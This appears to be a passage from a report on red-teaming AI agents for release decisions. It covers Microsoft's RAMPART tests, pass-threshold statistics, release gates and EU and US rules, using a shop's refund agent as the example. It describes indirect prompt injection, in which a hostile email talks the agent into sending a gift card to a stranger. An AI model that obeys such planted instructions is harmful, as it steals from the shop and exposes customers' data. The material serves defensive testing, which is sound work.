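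Microsoft wants the depth of testing to follow the risk. It contrasts an internal agent that answers common questions from a fixed set of documents with a customer-facing agent that can make financial transactions. The first gets a baseline scan and the second gets more exhaustive testing. The shop might use three tiers:

| Agent | Worst likely outcome | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about opening hours | A wrong answer | A few hundred fixed attacks |
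| Drafts replies that staff send | A leaked address that staff fail to notice | Fixed and adaptive attacks, with planted markers |
| Issues refunds by itself | Stolen money or leaked addresses | The full scan, component tests and open-ended work by people |

An agent's tier should depend on what its credentials allow it to do, not on its assigned job. If an agent that answers questions about opening hours runs under an account that can also read customer orders, it belongs in a higher tier.

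The guidance leaves the attack scenarios, the severity threshold and the choice of reviewers to each organisation. It rates the effort of setting up the requirement as "low" because it assumes the organisation has already installed Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent. That estimate is too low for the refund agent. Given the service's limits with function tools and mock tools, a pass would be little evidence that the rule check stops a payment.

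### How RAMPART turns a finding into a test

RAMPART, free software described in Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, lets developers turn a successful attack into a test that runs whenever someone changes the code. The test can catch the same fault if it returns six months later, which a written report can't do. RAMPART builds on PyRIT, which security researchers use mostly to find new faults in finished systems. RAMPART is for engineers who are still building a system. They write and run the tests, and treat a failure like any other bug.

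Suppose a tester finds that an email can talk the refund agent into sending a gift card to a stranger. The RAMPART test would work like this:

1. The test puts the hostile email in the staging mailbox.
2. It asks the agent to handle new messages, through a small piece of code called an adapter that the shop's engineers write.
3. An evaluator checks whether the agent called the gift card tool with the stranger's address. Another can check whether a gift card actually went out.
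4. RAMPART marks the run safe, unsafe, undetermined or failed because of a technical error.
5. It removes the email and repeats the test in a fresh session.

Microsoft's *Overview* calls this kind of test an attack. RAMPART also has probes, which pass when the agent does something it should, such as refunding an honest customer. The software comes with only one attack type, indirect prompt injection, so engineers have to add any others themselves.

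The adapter can easily produce a false pass. According to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, if the adapter reports only the agent's text, the evaluator that looks for tool calls never detects one. The gift card test would then pass every time, even if the agent sent gift cards. Engineers should run each new test once against a version of the agent that still has the fault and confirm that the test fails.

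Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* that the company's incident responders have already used RAMPART to handle real incidents.

### Is "safe in 80% of runs" a good rule?

Because a model can respond differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs. In an example from Microsoft's announcement, an action "must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs."

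Suppose the agent is really unsafe in 30% of runs, so it ought to fail. If the runs are independent, its chance of passing is the chance of zero, one or two unsafe runs out of ten:

*0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ = 2.8% + 12.1% + 23.3% ≈ 38%*

More runs help a lot. With 50 runs, the same agent passes only about 8% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for agents with other rates, and adds a stricter rule for comparison:

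| True share of unsafe runs | 10 runs, at least 8 safe | 50 runs, at least 40 safe | 10 runs, all safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99% | 60% |
| 10% | 93% | 99% | 35% |
| 20% | 68% | 58% | 11% |
| 30% | 38% | 8% | 3% |

An agent that is safe in exactly 80% of runs passes either 80% rule more than half the time. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is safe in at least 80% of runs, testers need at least 45 safe runs out of 50, or 90%. However, an agent that is unsafe in 10% of runs, half the allowed rate, would fail that test 38% of the time.

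The number of runs can also unintentionally change the rule. One of Microsoft's code examples sets the threshold at 80% with three runs. Two safe runs out of three is 67%, so all three have to be safe.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what the threshold does. Its *pytest Integration* page says that a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 80% of runs to be safe, but also that any unsafe run fails the whole group. If the second statement is right, the threshold only limits how many runs can end in an error or without a clear verdict. *CI Integration* repeats both statements. It also says that RAMPART doesn't change the test program's exit codes and that each run counts as a separate test, which suggests that a single unsafe run would stop an automated release. Engineers can check how their version behaves with a dummy test that is unsafe in one run out of ten.

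Technical errors count against the pass rate in a repeated test, but Microsoft's *Results and Reporting* leaves them out of the overall rates. If seven runs are safe and three crash, the test fails at the 80% threshold, while the overall safety rate is 100%. RAMPART's summary counts errors separately, and engineers should investigate each one because an attacker might be able to use a crash to get past a control.

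### Why an irreversible action needs a stricter rule

An 80% rule can suit faults that staff can easily correct, such as a reply in the wrong tone, but it doesn't suit payments. If the refund agent followed the instructions in one hostile email out of five, 20 such emails a month would lead to about four thefts. The shop may be able to cancel a card refund that hasn't settled, but it can't recover a spent gift card or undo the disclosure of a home address.

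Averaging over different attacks hides even more. If 19 attacks never work and one always does, the agent is still safe in 95% of runs. The Agent Governance Toolkit's default pass mark of 70% has the same weakness.

For the same reason, one confirmed success can justify blocking a release. A rate of one forbidden refund in 3,000 attacks depends on the mix of emails in the scan, so it doesn't measure how often the successful email would work again. To estimate that, testers should send the same email another 50 times. If it works in 20 of those runs, anyone who finds it has about a 40% chance of getting a refund on each attempt.

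An attack should count as confirmed if the payment records show the loss and the log shows how it happened, even if 50 reruns all fail. Money still moved once on staging, and the shop shouldn't release the agent until someone can explain why.

A success doesn't always justify blocking. Customers will sometimes get $40 for a kettle that arrived intact, as they did when staff read the emails, and the shop may accept some of that loss. Its release gate might therefore look like this:

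| Scan result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A forbidden payment takes effect, even once | Block |
| A customer's address reaches someone else, even once | Block |
| The rule check decides any component test wrongly | Block |
| The agent attempts forbidden payments twice as often as in the last release, but the rule check stops them all | Security reviewer decides |
| False claims within the rules cost more than $10 each on average | Block |
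| The agent wrongly refuses more than 2% of honest requests | Block |
| More than 1% of runs have incomplete logs | Repeat the scan |

The incomplete logs matter because a run that nobody can reconstruct isn't evidence of safety. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise want release decisions to take account of how completely an agent's steps are recorded, as well as how often attacks succeed.

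The shop should choose the numbers in the table itself, before the scan, because a team that has already seen a wrongful-refusal rate of 2.4% is more likely to think a limit of 2.5% is reasonable.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose the May scan finds that a customer can get a $60 gift card sent to someone else. Testers first triage the finding by confirming it, looking for its cause and deciding how serious it is. They check the payment records, restore a clean copy of staging and send the email ten more times, and it works four times. According to the log, the gift card request never went to the rule check. A thief could spend the card within minutes, so the finding blocks the release.

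The developer could tell the model never to send gift cards to third parties, or route the gift card tool through the rule check. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* compares these two kinds of fix on a demonstration bank support agent. The agent had a well-tested authorisation check for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client record services, which were added later, never called it. On the same 72 test prompts, the agent broke the authorisation policy in 8% of cases with no fix, 6% with stronger instructions, and none with a rule that covered every service. Microsoft makes both the testing tool and the enforcement tool, and the test cases were synthetic, but the result is what one would expect when the fault is a missing check.

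After the fix, testers should try more than the original email. They should use a script to request forbidden gift cards directly, then vary the amount, recipient, excuse and entry point. They should also test any other tool that can give away something of value, such as store credit. Microsoft's ASSERT, the testing tool from the bank demonstration, can help because it generates cases across whatever dimensions the developer lists.

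If the developer changed only the instructions, testers also need to repeat the attack many times. It must fail 59 times in a row before they can say with 95% confidence that it works less than 5% of the time.

The next step is to test legitimate tasks, since the new rule might block some of them. For example, someone who received a toaster as a present may have a good reason to want a gift card instead of a refund to the buyer's card. In a second test of Microsoft's bank agent, people falsely claimed authority to see an account, and nothing in the request's fields distinguished them from honest customers. On 120 new cases, stronger instructions and a separate classifier each removed all the violations. But the agent with stronger instructions mishandled legitimate requests in 47% of cases, compared with 27% for the classifier. Microsoft says the classifier improved the handling of legitimate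 requests, but the original agent's figure was also 27%, which few banks would accept in an agent they were about to release.

When the fix passes, the team adds the original email and a few of its variants to the regression tests. These tests can still miss the fault if it comes back, so Microsoft's announcement goes too far in claiming that a fault encoded in this way "never silently regresses." If the email worked 10% of the time, ten runs would miss the fault about 35% of the time, although repeating the tests on every change would probably catch it eventually.

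### Who may grant an exception?

Microsoft's guidance describes no exceptions, but someone will ask for one the first time a gate blocks a release the week before a big sale. The team that built the agent shouldn't decide whether to grant it, because that team has a deadline to meet. At the shop, an exception could require approval from both the manager whose budget would cover the loss and a security reviewer who can judge whether the loss estimate is believable.

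A written exception should state the finding, the version of the agent, the largest loss the shop expects and an end date, after which the gate automatically blocks again. A temporary control may make an exception unnecessary. For example, if the shop launches with the gift card tool switched off, testers can rerun the affected attacks on that version, and it may pass. A manager should not be able to accept the leak of a customer's address in the same way as a $60 loss, because the customer bears most of the harm from a leak.

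### Tuning the agent to the gate

Once a release depends on a test, developers have a reason to make the agent pass that particular test, and the crudest way is to rerun the test until it does. Suppose the test requires at least eight safe runs out of ten. An agent that is unsafe in 30% of runs has a 38% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 76% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The release decision should therefore count every run, and nobody should repeat a failed test unless they have changed the agent or found a fault in the test.

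This temptation grows with the number of tests. Suppose each of the shop's 40 regression attacks uses the ten-run, 80% rule, and the agent is unsafe in 10% of runs on each. That rate is well within the limit, but the agent would still fail at least one of the 40 tests about 95% of the time. Developers who see constant false alarms soon learn to press "retry." For payments, testing the rule check directly works better, since its result shouldn't vary from run to run.

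Tuning can also happen without bad intent. A developer reads the failed emails, adds an instruction that deals with them, and gets a perfect score on emails of that kind. In its bank demonstration, Microsoft advises testing a fix on cases that weren't used to design it. The shop could have its security reviewer keep a fifth of the attacks private and report only whether the agent passed. Even this private set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who submits ten fixes and keeps the one that passes has tuned the agent to attacks he has never read. The reviewer needs to replace some of the private attacks after each release.

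RAMPART gives engineers control of the tests, so they are more likely to fix problems quickly, but they can also weaken a test. A simple safeguard is to require the security reviewer's approval for any change that lowers a threshold, reduces the number of runs or deletes an attack.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act treats the company that makes a model differently from the business that builds or uses an agent. The Act's only duty directly relevant to the model maker's own red teaming here is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to have a large effect across the EU market, have had to conduct and document adversarial testing of those models. The duty doesn't require them to test the shop's gift card tool, so the shop can't substitute that testing for its own scan.

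For agents, the main question is whether the Act classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include those with uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They also include certain products already under EU safety law, and the safety components of those products. The refund agent probably falls into neither group, but an agent that decides who gets a loan probably falls into the first.

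The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The amendment's recitals, which explain its purpose, list "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. They set no attack success rate that a system has to meet.

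SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* quotes a definition of "provider" that includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A lender that builds a loan agent on another company's model would therefore be the agent's provider, with a provider's duties on risk management and cybersecurity. A lender that buys a finished agent would be a deployer, with lighter duties under Article 26 of the Act, including following the provider's instructions, arranging human oversight and monitoring the agent in use.

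Under the amendment, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties apply can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly after that date, in which case the full requirements apply. The recitals don't specify whether replacing the model is a significant change, so a lender planning to do so should get legal advice as well as a new scan. The European Commission has to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on the plans that providers must make for monitoring high-risk systems after release.

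Some duties already apply to ordinary agents. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems. These include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. None of these duties requires the shop to attack its refund agent before release.

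### US standards for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, is still developing its guidance. In February 2026 it launched a programme to develop technical standards and guidance for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the programme's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. CAISI also asked for public comments on securing agents, due by 9 March according to Captain Compliance.

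None of this requires a company to run a scan, and NIST's guidance is generally voluntary. But the law firm Pillsbury expects that the programme may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements and supplier checks. A company that sells refund agents to shops could then have to show its scan results to win a contract.
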